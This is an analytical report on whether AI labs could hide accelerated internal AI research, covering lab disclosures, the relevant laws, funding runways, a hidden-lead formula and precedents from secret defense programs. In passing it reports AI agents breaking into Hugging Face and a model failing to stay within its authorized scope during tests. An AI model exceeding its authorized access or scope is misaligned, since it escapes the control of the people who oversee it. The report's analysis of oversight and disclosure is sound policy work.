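| "Model 3" (Anthropic) | August–September 2026 | November 5, 2026 | 1 to 3 months |
| "Model 4" (Anthropic) | September–October 2026 | November 5, 2026 | Up to 2 months |
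| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Before September 28, 2026 | September 28, 2026, through the press | Unknown |
| Mathematics model (OpenAI) | September 2026 or earlier | September 2026 | Unknown |

Anthropic's poll shows that research staff were using Mythos Preview in March. Fortune reported the model's existence late that month, after Anthropic left draft material where outsiders could find it. Anthropic announced the model in April.

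The dates for the numbered models come from METR's report, via The Indian Express. METR used codenames that Anthropic supplied, so outsiders can't easily match the models to products. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.2 four days after METR's report, and that model may be one of the three. METR also listed an "Unreleased 2022" model, which may be the early Claude that Anthropic said in 2023 it had trained and held back.

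OpenAI's two models became known in different ways. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed The Wall Street Journal's story that the company had dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope it was authorized to work in. OpenAI itself announced the mathematics model's work, with a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In October it published 722 papers by the model without releasing the model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

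Restricting a model doesn't necessarily slow a lab's research. In August OpenAI confined GPT-6 Astra, then its newest model, to high-security research environments because of its possible hacking abilities. The computing power used for one kind of training experiment on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. An outsider who heard only about the restriction could easily have overestimated how much it slowed the lab.

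### What prompted the disclosures

OpenAI set its research-intern target alongside a $1.4 trillion plan for computing power, so the need to raise a great deal of outside money was part of the context from the start. Disclosing a target also carries little competitive risk, because it doesn't show rivals how the company will reach it.

Anthropic published its June post three days after announcing its confidential draft prospectus. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reports that some observers saw the post as an attempt to stir up hype. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused the company of using safety rhetoric to win regulations that would slow its rivals, an accusation Anthropic denied. But the post doesn't read entirely like a sales pitch, because it argues that the world should have the option of pausing frontier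 AI development, and a company whose revenue depends on new models would not normally bring that up with investors.

In September, incidents and rivalry mattered more. OpenAI's post came after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and TechRadar suggests that the company might not otherwise have published some of its remarks about defending against dangerous AI. Anthropic released its index 11 days later. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that, between the two releases, the Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic said it wanted to narrow the gap between what labs know and what the public knows. It may also have wanted to match OpenAI, though Coxon's resignation and accusation would have been reason enough to publish something.

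Anthropic included the statement about acceleration in its prospectus because of securities law, but the METR investigation began as a safety measure. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. The most detailed evidence so far came from an evaluator with no money in the company, which counts against the idea that labs disclose acceleration mainly because of investors. Still, Anthropic let METR investigate in a year when it was preparing to sell shares, and it may have benefited from a reputation for openness.

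### What the law requires about internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, is the US law in force that deals most directly with models a lab has not released. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk of a model evading oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

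The act exempts the summaries from the state's public records law, so the public can't get them. A company must publish a report on a model only when it makes that model available to others, so it can keep a model inside indefinitely without publishing one. It can also black out trade secrets. A lab that had tripled its research speed and judged this safe could comply with the act without telling the public.

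New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments in 2026 made it similar to California's law, but developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Neither law counts faster research in itself as an incident.

The European Union's AI Act mostly applies once a company puts a model on the European market, and it exempts research and testing before then. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages that accompany the rules, says the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service. A lab could claim that exemption for a model that only does research, though a regulator might answer that the research is essential to the lab's next product. In principle, officials can still learn of a large model early, because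 a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass a set amount of training computation.

None of these laws requires a lab to report how fast its research is going. OpenAI has argued that the law should require this, and that governments should make companies publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. Such a rule would appeal to any lab that is willing to disclose but doesn't want to be the only one.

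### Reasons to keep quiet

Anthropic said it made the redactions because of competitors. McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that helping other labs go faster would worsen the risks METR was worried about. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which would have helped competitors decide where to focus their own effort. Competitors can learn much less from the 1.9 figure alone.

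A lab's own safety rules can discourage it from reporting that AI speeds up its research a lot. Anthropic's policy attaches extra duties to a doubling of progress, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters in practice. Anthropic's private central estimate was below two, so its public statement was accurate, and there is no evidence that it chose the wording to avoid the threshold. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low.

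Fear of new federal rules was probably a weaker reason for labs to stay quiet in the autumn of 2026. Ghaffary reported that Trump dismissed worries about AI as "a hoax" in September and rejected new regulation. A future administration might react differently to a lab that announced a fivefold speed-up in its research.

Public alarm is harder for a company to predict. After METR's report, several forecasters shortened their estimates of when AI would automate AI research, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause, as thezvi recounts. Anthropic has said it would probably slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same. It also warned in June that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that a lab that secretly continued through a pause could inherit the lead. If the labs agreed to slow down, a lab that kept accelerating would have more reason to hide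 it than any lab has today.

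## How long an AI lab could go without showing results

A lab that hides its acceleration still has to pay for chips and staff. If the money runs short it must ask for more, and the people it asks will want to know how the work is going. Funding therefore puts a time limit on silence. One can estimate the limit from a lab's runway, the time it can keep paying its bills without new money:

runway = cash ÷ (yearly spending − yearly revenue)

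A hypothetical lab with $6 billion in the bank that spends $15 billion a year and earns $3 billion has a runway of half a year. If a funding round takes three months to arrange, the lab has to start showing investors its work within three months, and again before the next round. If the same lab earned $15 billion a year, it would have no shortfall and the formula would set no limit.

### Anthropic's three years

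Anthropic had about $230 billion in cash after its listing in November 2026, according to The Irish Times. At the end of June, before the listing, it still held $131.7 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding, thezvi points out, so it had used up less than $10 billion of its investors' money.

Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that Anthropic sold 956.4 million new shares in the listing at $83 each, above its advertised range, raising about $79 billion before fees. The co-founders sold another $2 billion of their own shares, and the private sale to business partners added $26 billion. The banks also had an option to sell extra shares. If they sold 15% more, the public sale would reach about $93.5 billion and Anthropic would receive about $12 billion more.

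Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 30, 2027, under purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of them for computing, according to Observer. At that rate, $230 billion would cover Anthropic's bills for roughly three years without any sales.

That figure is too generous, mainly because the bills are growing. Computing and infrastructure took 58% of revenue in the September quarter, a rate of about $39 billion a year. The $70.7 billion is nearly twice that, though accountants may record a payment and the matching expense in different years. The remaining $830 billion of commitments runs to 2045 and averages only about $46 billion a year, but payments are probably heavier in the early years because about $450 billion of cloud contracts run for seven to ten years. Anthropic also keeps signing new contracts, and its total commitments rose from about $807 billion in October to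 $900.9 billion in the November 10 filing. *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (Collins, 2026) quotes the company telling investors that it might make investments "that may seem irresponsibly large at first glance".

Anthropic can't easily cut its cloud bills if money gets tight. It has to pay Google $111 billion and Microsoft $31 billion "regardless of actual usage", according to thezvi, and most of its cloud contracts can't be canceled.

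The $70.7 billion also leaves out salaries and most other costs. In the first nine months of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of about 4% of revenue, so its costs were roughly $34.5 billion. Computing and infrastructure made up $18.8 billion of that. The other $15.7 billion, equivalent to $21 billion a year, includes pay in shares, which uses no cash, so adding all of it to the $70.7 billion somewhat overstates the cash spent.

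The table divides $230 billion by the yearly shortfall under four assumptions. "Recent revenue" means September-quarter revenue, about $16.9 billion, multiplied by four.

| Assumption | Yearly spending | Yearly revenue | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments only, no revenue | $71 billion | None | 3.3 years |
| Commitments and other costs, no revenue | $92 billion | None | 2.5 years |
| Same costs, half of recent revenue | $92 billion | $34 billion | 4 years |
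| Same costs, recent revenue | $92 billion | $68 billion | Nearly 10 years |

The first two rows describe a lab that has stopped selling. That would make secrecy difficult, because everyone would notice if Claude disappeared. Customers would move to OpenAI within days, since 79% of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage-based sales, and many of the staff would follow. The lab might have enough cash for another two years but not enough staff.

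The more practical way to hide acceleration is to keep selling models at the usual pace and say nothing about the research. Revenue would then keep coming in, as in the last row, and if it grew by a little over a third, it would cover the shortfall. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the September quarter alone, but thezvi thought this was poor growth for the company and linked it to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals'. A lab that held back its best work for long could expect more such quarters, and it would have to show results to keep its customers before it ran out of money.

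### A lab that has to keep asking

OpenAI is closer to the invented lab. Its operating loss in the second quarter of 2026 was $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. At that rate, $10 billion would last about eleven weeks. The loss includes pay in shares, so the cash would probably last longer, but OpenAI still needs much more outside money than Anthropic currently does. It doesn't plan to go public before 2027, so for now it has to raise that money from private investors and lenders.

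A lab in this position has to show evidence to new investors in each funding round. It can do so under confidentiality agreements, as companies raising private money usually do. But a lab that raises money every few months has at most a few months before investors ask for evidence again, while Anthropic might have years.

### How far ahead a silent lab could get

Rivals and governments would care less about the length of the silence than about how far ahead the lab was when it ended. A simple formula gives a rough idea:

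hidden lead = (s − 1) × r × T

If a lab secretly multiplies its normal progress of r per year by s and stays silent for T years, outsiders expect it to gain r × T, but it gains s × r × T. Its hidden lead is the difference, (s − 1) × r × T.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the public index that Anthropic adapted for its own use, offers a unit for r. OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150 on it. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. With r rounded to 15, a lab that secretly doubled its speed and kept quiet for half a year would be ahead of expectations by

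(2 − 1) × 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 points

This is an illustration, not an estimate of any real lab's lead. For comparison, these are four successive record holders on the index, from Epoch AI's published table.

| Model | Release | Score | Gain on the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | September 2024 | 136.6 | |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 |
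| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 |

A lead of 7.5 points is larger than any of these gains and more than three times the typical one. Public leads since then have been short-lived. By November 19, 2026, ten days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched it on the index, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. If one of two labs this closely matched were holding back a model that scored 7.5 points higher, nobody outside could see its lead.

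The formula also gives the lead as time. At double speed, a lab that has been silent for six months is six months ahead.

The answer depends heavily on s, the number outsiders know least about. Over half a year, the values of 1.3 and 3 that METR considered possible for Anthropic give leads of about 2 and 15 points. A 2-point lead would be hard to detect, since Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, spans almost 7 points.

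The formula assumes that the speed-up arrives all at once. If the lab's speed instead rises steadily from 1 to 2 over the six months, the lead is half as large, 3.75 points. The lead is also 3.75 points if the lab reaches 2 at once but its rivals have secretly reached 1.5. If better models make the next ones arrive faster still, s keeps rising and the formula underestimates the lead.

The normal rate of progress also changes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. Outsiders could see the speedup from this new method because labs sold models that used it, though only after enough models had come out to show a trend. If a lab kept such a method to itself, the gains would not appear in the index.

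With a runway of two and a half years, the same arithmetic gives a lead of 37.5 points. That is more than twice the rise from o1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released 14 months after o1-mini. No lab could plausibly hide a lead that large, because it would have to turn down enormous sales for years and some of the thousands of people who knew would talk. A hidden lead of several months is much more plausible.

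### Safe Superintelligence

Some labs have gone a long time without showing the public anything. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with the stated aim of building only one product, a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion within four months. By April 2025 its investors included Alphabet and Nvidia, and it was valued at $32 billion, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*.

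In July 2026 Nvidia invested in SSI again. The investment was $5 billion and brought SSI's total funding to $8 billion, according to Economist figures cited by Singh in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*. A month later the Israeli newspaper Globes put the total at $7 billion. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) described SSI as "a lab with no product" and reported that it planned to increase its computing power tenfold within a year.

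SSI is the best example of investors not forcing a lab to show results in public. It had nothing to sell for more than two years, and investors still gave it billions. Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 new research labs, founded over two years, that had together raised $23 billion. Less than 35% had released anything commercial, and only slightly more than half had published code.

However, Nvidia (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI "after obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research", so SSI showed at least one funder work that it kept from the public. SSI also had Sutskever's reputation, and the announcement lists his part in earlier breakthroughs, from the image-recognition system AlexNet to the GPT models. Members of Congress funded the atomic bomb in 1944 partly because they trusted General Marshall, who asked them to, and SSI's first investors seem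 to have trusted Sutskever in a similar way. Several investors also had a commercial reason. Nvidia sells chips, and Alphabet announced a deal to sell SSI access to its own chips in the week that Reuters reported its investment.

SSI needs much less money to stay silent than the largest labs would. Its $8 billion would cover Anthropic's computing commitments for about six weeks. Success would also use up SSI's money faster. If SSI had been spending $500 million a year, $8 billion would last 16 years. If tenfold computing power raised its spending to $4 billion a year, the same money would last two years. A lab that finds something worth scaling up needs many more chips, and raising the money to buy them may end its silence.

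SSI may already be under growing pressure to show results. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in late August that investors wanted to see progress and that a first model might be close. SSI does not appear to have released one by the end of November.

### Google and Meta

Google and Meta have little need to persuade investors about any one project, because advertising pays for their research. Alphabet, Google's parent, made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025, and Meta made about $60 billion. By the runway formula, neither company has a limit on how long it could go without showing results.

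Alphabet's and Meta's accounts also show less about AI spending than Anthropic's. Alphabet puts the cost of developing its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", along with corporate costs and philanthropy. Meta reports results for two businesses, its apps and its headsets and glasses, and includes most of its AI spending in the first. Shareholders trying to find out what Google DeepMind costs have much the same problem as congressmen had in 1944 with the Manhattan Project, which was funded under budget headings such as "Expediting Production".

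Shareholders can object to how much a company spends in total. When Meta said in October 2025 that its spending would rise sharply, its shares fell about 11% in a day. It sold $30 billion of bonds around the same time, so even a company this profitable sometimes needs lenders. But bond buyers look mainly at whether advertising revenue will cover the interest, so Meta can satisfy them without discussing how fast its research is progressing. Mark Zuckerberg also controls a majority of Meta's votes, and Google's founders control a majority of Alphabet's, so unhappy shareholders can do little except sell.

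Dependence on investors seems to explain only part of why labs talk about AI speeding up their work. The detailed internal measurements published in 2026 came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on investors, but Google and Meta, which didn't need the money, have also reported some acceleration. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that an AI system called AlphaEvolve had sped up one component of the training of its Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Two months later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had seen "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and that the improvement was slow but undeniable. Perhaps the two companies wanted to impress researchers they hoped to hire, or customers, or each other.

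With only four companies to compare, the difference could also have other causes. Anthropic's safety policy requires it to estimate its own acceleration, and a company without such a policy may have fewer figures to publish. Google and Meta still release models regularly, so any silence on their part concerns the pace of research, not the results.

### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng founded the Chinese lab DeepSeek in 2023 and paid for it from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. He said in a 2024 interview that the lab had never lacked money and that its problem was US restrictions on advanced chips. With no outside investors, he could decide alone how long to wait for results and how much to disclose.

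Liang chose to disclose a great deal. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models and has published papers on how it trained them, in more detail than most American labs now offer. It was among the most open labs even though it had no funders to persuade, so the need to persuade funders doesn't fully explain how much a lab discloses. Liang said openness was a matter of culture and also helped attract talented people. Recruits may therefore have influenced DeepSeek's disclosures more than funders did.

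DeepSeek surprised people even though it had published its work. It released its V3 model in December 2024 and reported in a paper that the final training run had cost under $6 million. Investors reacted a month later, after the lab released a reasoning model, R1, although much of what alarmed them had been public for weeks. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value.

Even a patient private owner has limited money. A hedge fund can pay for an AI lab from its own earnings, but not from its clients' savings. If High-Flyer managed $10 billion, made a 30% gain and kept a fifth of the gain, it would earn $600 million in a year, less than a hundredth of what Anthropic owes for computing in the year to September 2027. DeepSeek has kept up partly by being unusually efficient. If the next stage of AI research requires tens of billions of dollars, an owner of this size would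 have to raise money from others and answer their questions.

### After the last share sale

According to The Irish Times, Anthropic has indicated that the listing was probably its last sale of new shares for the foreseeable future, because it is close to making a profit and can now borrow more easily. It could probably have sold more, since investors asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were available. The price closed at about $97 on the first day.

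This weakens the main reason to expect openness from Anthropic, because a company loses very little from an undervalued share price when it isn't selling new shares. It can wait for rivals to fall behind before it explains why the price should be higher.

A lab that borrows has less reason to show research results than one that sells shares. A lender gets back a fixed sum with interest however well the company does, so news that research has doubled in speed matters much less to a lender than to a shareholder. Lenders mostly want to know that revenue will cover the payments. According to thezvi, credit agencies rate Anthropic's bonds BB+, one notch below investment grade, so lenders do have questions, but a lab could answer most of them with sales figures.

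Other shareholders also can't force the company to be more open by voting, because a special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Irish Times notes that ordinary investors have almost no say in how the company is run.

However, a listed company has to keep its filings current, including, in Anthropic's case, the statement that it expects its progress to double. The listing therefore removed much of the financial pressure to reveal good news but added a legal duty that continues after the company has raised the money. That duty produces less detail than the financial pressure did.

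Insider-trading law adds some internal pressure to publish. People who know something material that the public doesn't generally can't trade the company's shares until it comes out. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, and many of them would like to sell some. If research staff widely knew about a large secret speed-up, the company would have to bar hundreds of them from selling until it became public. Those employees would have a strong personal reason to want it published, and colleagues might well ask why they couldn't trade.

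A long runway makes it easier for a lab to delay a model as well as keep secrets. Amodei said on the day of the listing that the money "strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", and that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. Eleven days later he announced the delay to its next frontier model, which a lab with half a year of cash could hardly have afforded.

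To outsiders, a cautious lab and a secretive one can look alike for a while, because both stop releasing their best models. Anthropic could use its existing internal models for research during such a pause, and T in the formula would keep growing. The public learned from the announcement that new releases would wait, which is more than a secretive lab would have disclosed, but not how fast research would go in the meantime.

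## Private companies that do secret work for the government

A defense contractor's shareholders may expect news about work that the government forbids it to disclose. Lockheed was in that position when it built the F-117, and several AI labs have begun to take on classified work.

### Lockheed's $10 million

In 1974 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, asked aircraft companies for ideas for a plane that radar would struggle to detect. It did not invite Lockheed, which had spent years reducing the radar reflections of spy planes it built for the CIA. DARPA did not know about that work, and Lockheed's executives needed a letter from the CIA before they could describe even limited details of it to DARPA, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* (1992). DARPA then let the company join the study on a $1 contract.

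Lockheed paid for its early stealth work itself. In 1975 two managers and five engineers prepared a proposal with the company's discretionary funds, as the F-117 Stealth Fighter Association's *Project Harvey* recounts. The following year the Pentagon offered $20 million for two test aircraft, $10 million less than Ben Rich of Lockheed's Skunk Works needed. Lockheed had just lost billions on an airliner, and its top executives were alarmed when Rich asked the company for the rest. He and the company's president, Lawrence Kitchen, took the request to the board, which approved the money.

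Lockheed's directors had judged the technology much as private investors would, and paid $10 million, a third of the cost. Ordinary shareholders could not make that judgment. The sum was about 0.3% of Lockheed's yearly sales, far too little for securities law to require the company to disclose it, and the project became a black program soon afterward. The government moved its management from DARPA to a special Air Force office to tighten security.

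Secrecy also hid the program's troubles. When the Pentagon confirmed the F-117's existence in 1988, officers presented it as a model of efficient purchasing. The Air Force later told a Senate subcommittee that development costs had risen 53% and that, after two test aircraft crashed, the schedule had slipped by almost a year.

### Rules that keep secrets out of company filings

Two SEC rules from 1968 deal with classified information. Rule 171 applies to prospectuses, and Rule 0-6 applies to annual and quarterly reports, among other documents. In the Code of Federal Regulations, both are titled *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy* and have nearly the same wording.

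Both rules forbid a company to include classified information in its SEC filings, whatever other disclosure rules require. The company must first show the material to the relevant agency, then file a statement from the agency that the information is classified or that the agency has yet to decide. The SEC therefore knows that information has been left out, though it may not know what it is.

The Securities Exchange Act requires companies to keep accurate books and adequate accounting controls. Section 13(b)(3)(A) lifts those duties for a company that cooperates with an agency on a national security matter, if the agency's head has given it a specific written directive under the president's authority. Each directive expires after a year unless the agency renews it.

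The SEC Historical Society's *Proposed Amendatory Language (S. 305)* (1977), a draft of this exemption, explains that without it a company might break the law by disguising a secret activity in its books or failing to describe the activity to its accountants. The draft applied only where accurate books would reveal classified information. Congress enacted a broader version that covers national security matters in general.

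President George W. Bush assigned the power to issue these directives to John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, in the White House's *Assignment of Function Relating to Granting of Authority* (2006). Salon's *Secrets or lies, and maybe both* (2006) suggested that Negroponte could let telephone companies leave National Security Agency payments off their books. Salon had no evidence that he had done so.

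The law requires an annual report to the two congressional intelligence committees on every directive in force at any time in the previous year. Shareholders never see these reports. Representative Jan Schakowsky of Illinois thought the requirement was looser. In a letter that her office published with *Schakowsky Asks Negropante to Explain Waiver That Could Protect Corporations* (2006), she wrote that Negroponte had to report only the directives active each October 1, so he could let them all expire the day before.

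None of these provisions suspends the law against fraud. They are also of limited use to an AI lab, because the executive order on classification lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. A lab that speeds up its research with its own money therefore can't have that result classified to keep it out of its prospectus, though it might be forbidden to tell investors if it achieved the same result under a secret contract.

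### The Navy's A-12

A secret program can still affect a company's profits, which appear in its accounts. The Navy's A-12, a stealthy attack plane designed to fly from aircraft carriers, was a special access program from the beginning. (Lockheed's spy plane for the CIA, also called the A-12, is unrelated.)

General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas won the A-12 development contract in January 1988 and agreed to divide the work, profits and losses about equally. The Navy and the companies would share extra costs between the target price of $4.379 billion and the ceiling of $4.777 billion, and the companies would pay everything above the ceiling, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). If the work cost $1 billion more than the ceiling, each company would lose about $500 million.

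| Date | What happened | Who learned of the trouble |
|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | A Navy cost analyst noted a possible overrun of some $200 million above the ceiling | Some of the Navy's program managers |
| April 5, 1990 | McDonnell Douglas's aircraft division prepared an estimate that projected a loss | The company |
| April 26, 1990 | Defense Secretary Dick Cheney announced that the program would continue and the plane would fly in early 1991 | Nobody new |
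| June 1, 1990 | The companies reported a delay and an overrun they could not absorb | The Navy |
| July 18, 1990 | General Dynamics reported a charge of about $450 million | Shareholders and the public |
| January 7, 1991 | The Navy canceled the contract | Everyone |

General Dynamics' shareholders therefore heard about the overrun less than seven weeks after the Navy did. On the same day, McDonnell Douglas reported a $57 million profit and took no charge for the A-12, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Defense Firms' Results Differ on Same Program*. The company estimated the overrun at about $140 million and expected to recover the money from the Navy, although it had not yet filed a claim.

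Investors could see that the two reports were inconsistent. General Dynamics' charge included $400 million for its half of the expected development overrun, so anyone who knew that the partners shared losses equally could work out McDonnell Douglas's half. A company that shares a secret contract has to consider what its partner's disclosures might reveal, as well as its own.

Analysts disagreed about McDonnell Douglas's decision. Phil Friedman of the brokerage Paine Webber thought it made no sense, while Howard Rubel of C. J. Lawrence thought neither company was wrong. The Inspector General later found that McDonnell Douglas had counted on claims it had not submitted and on cost savings that were "vague and unsupported". Secrecy probably made it harder for analysts to tell which company was right, but it doesn't explain why the two companies differed, since both worked under the same security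 rules and accounting principles.

McDonnell Douglas did disclose some of the contract's problems. In its report for the June quarter, it warned that the contract could become unprofitable if its cost cutting failed, and in the next report it admitted that the schedule had slipped. It eventually set aside $350 million in 1990, according to Boeing (1998), which had since bought the company. In 1991 it raised the potential charge by $150 million because ending its suppliers' contracts would cost more than it had expected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *McDonnell Says Potential Charge Is Up $150 Million*.

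The companies' public accounts also led to questions in Congress. Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, was one of the few members entitled to the full details of special access programs. On October 4, 1990, he cited published reports of the two companies' results and asked the Inspector General why partners who shared losses equally had reported such different ones. Aspin could see this clear discrepancy because the companies reported to shareholders, although the Pentagon was also supposed to be briefing him in secret. Representative Andy Ireland had already prompted an inquiry in June.

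The SEC's response was slow and mild. Its investigation of McDonnell Douglas's accounting became public at a hearing in October 1991 (Los Angeles Times, 1991). The SEC (1996) finally sued over the C-17, an ordinary military cargo plane, alleging that the company should have recognized a loss on it in 1990. McDonnell Douglas paid $500,000 without admitting or denying the charge. According to Aviation Week's *MDC to settle SEC charges stemming from C-17 overruns*, the settlement also ended the inquiry into the company's A-12 accounting.

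The companies sued the government over the cancellation in June 1991, and the government had parts of the suit kept secret, according to another Los Angeles Times (1991) story. They won a judgment in 1998, but in 2007 a court upheld the cancellation, as the Justice Department's *Court Rules in Government’s Favor On Cancelled Navy Contract* (2007) announced. The companies argued that the Navy had withheld knowledge they needed to build the plane. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that state secrets prevented any court from deciding whether that was true, and the two sides settled in 2014. Shareholders learned about the loss fairly promptly, but they didn't learn its final size for 23 years, partly because of secrecy.

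Lockheed's shareholders recently had a similar experience. In April 2024 the company warned them that it could lose more than $1 billion on a classified program in its missile division (Breaking Defense, *Lockheed Martin projects potential $1 billion loss on classified program*, 2024). By the end of the year it had lost $1.4 billion on that program and $555 million on a classified aircraft (Breaking Defense, *Lockheed hit by $2B in charges on 2 classified programs*, 2025). Another $950 million loss on the aircraft followed in July 2025, when analysts repeatedly asked executives why anyone should trust their risk assessments (Breaking Defense, 2025).

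Lockheed Martin's total losses on the aircraft had reached $1.8 billion by its third-quarter report. Because of those losses, Defense Daily's *Lockheed Martin Takes Fixed Price, Production Lot Charges on “P958” Program* raised the question of whether the aircraft was a fast drone called the SR-72. The company did not return the reporter's call. Shareholders have filed a class action over Lockheed's losses on secret work. Sarah Abrams, who writes about insurance for company directors, points out that firms must disclose material financial information even though classified contracts limit what investors can see.

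Lockheed's investors thus learn from its accounts what a secret aircraft has cost them, but not what it is or how well it works. If it flew twice as far as planned, the accounts would look the same until the Pentagon bought more of it. An AI lab's investors would likewise learn of a large loss on secret government work, but not of a technical success until the government bought more.

### The labs' defense contracts

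In mid-2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for national security. Officials announced the companies and the maximum sums, but much of how the military uses the models is secret because it happens on classified networks. Details can still leak, as in February 2026, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the military had used Anthropic's Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

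Anthropic's models were then the most established on the Pentagon's classified networks, but the two sides were arguing over the terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei stated the company's position publicly, and employees of rival labs supported it in an open letter.

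On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation the government had normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks. Anthropic sued. In late March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with several other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to run their AI systems on classified networks.

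Lockheed could hardly have fought the US government in public like this, because the government accounts for about three-quarters of its sales. Anthropic's whole $200 million contract equals only about 0.6% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Losing the government as a customer didn't put off other funders either, as the success of the November listing showed.

When the government supplies so little of a company's revenue, it can't buy the company's silence and has to rely on its legal powers, which can be frightening. Anthropic told the court that the designation could cost it billions of dollars in revenue, mainly because other companies might stop using Claude. But a threat that large also gives a company good reason to speak out publicly.

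### A Manhattan Project for AI

Some people want the government to go further and run the research itself. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the United States would start some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought private labs could not protect their secrets from foreign spies. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across most mental tasks. It wanted the government to work through long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies.

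The nearest thing so far to a Manhattan Project for AI is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the program to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. But the program's purpose is to apply AI to science at the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the government has publicized it widely.

The best-known critics are Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that other countries would respond if the United States raced for control of such a powerful technology, and that China would probably discover the project and might sabotage it. This argument depends heavily on detection, because China could not attack a project that stayed hidden until it succeeded. However, a rival that merely suspected a project might be more dangerous than one that could see it.

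In 2024, Rose Hadshar, Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organization, concluded that merging the labs into a single Western project would probably do more harm than good. They were unsure whether it would improve security, but thought it would put too much power in one place. Secrecy would make that worse, because the few legislators who knew about the project would have to check it alone.

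### Could appropriations hide one?

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest a combined total of roughly $725 billion in 2026, mostly in data centers and equipment, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet later increased their planned investment.

| Yearly sum, 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Planned investment by the four companies | About 725 |
| Defense Department research, development and testing | About 145 |
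| Published US intelligence spending | 109 |

The companies' investment is about five times the Pentagon's research budget. No hidden appropriation could match it, but a secret project would only have to match one leading lab. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was spending on computing and infrastructure at a rate of about $39 billion a year, more than a quarter of the Pentagon's research budget.

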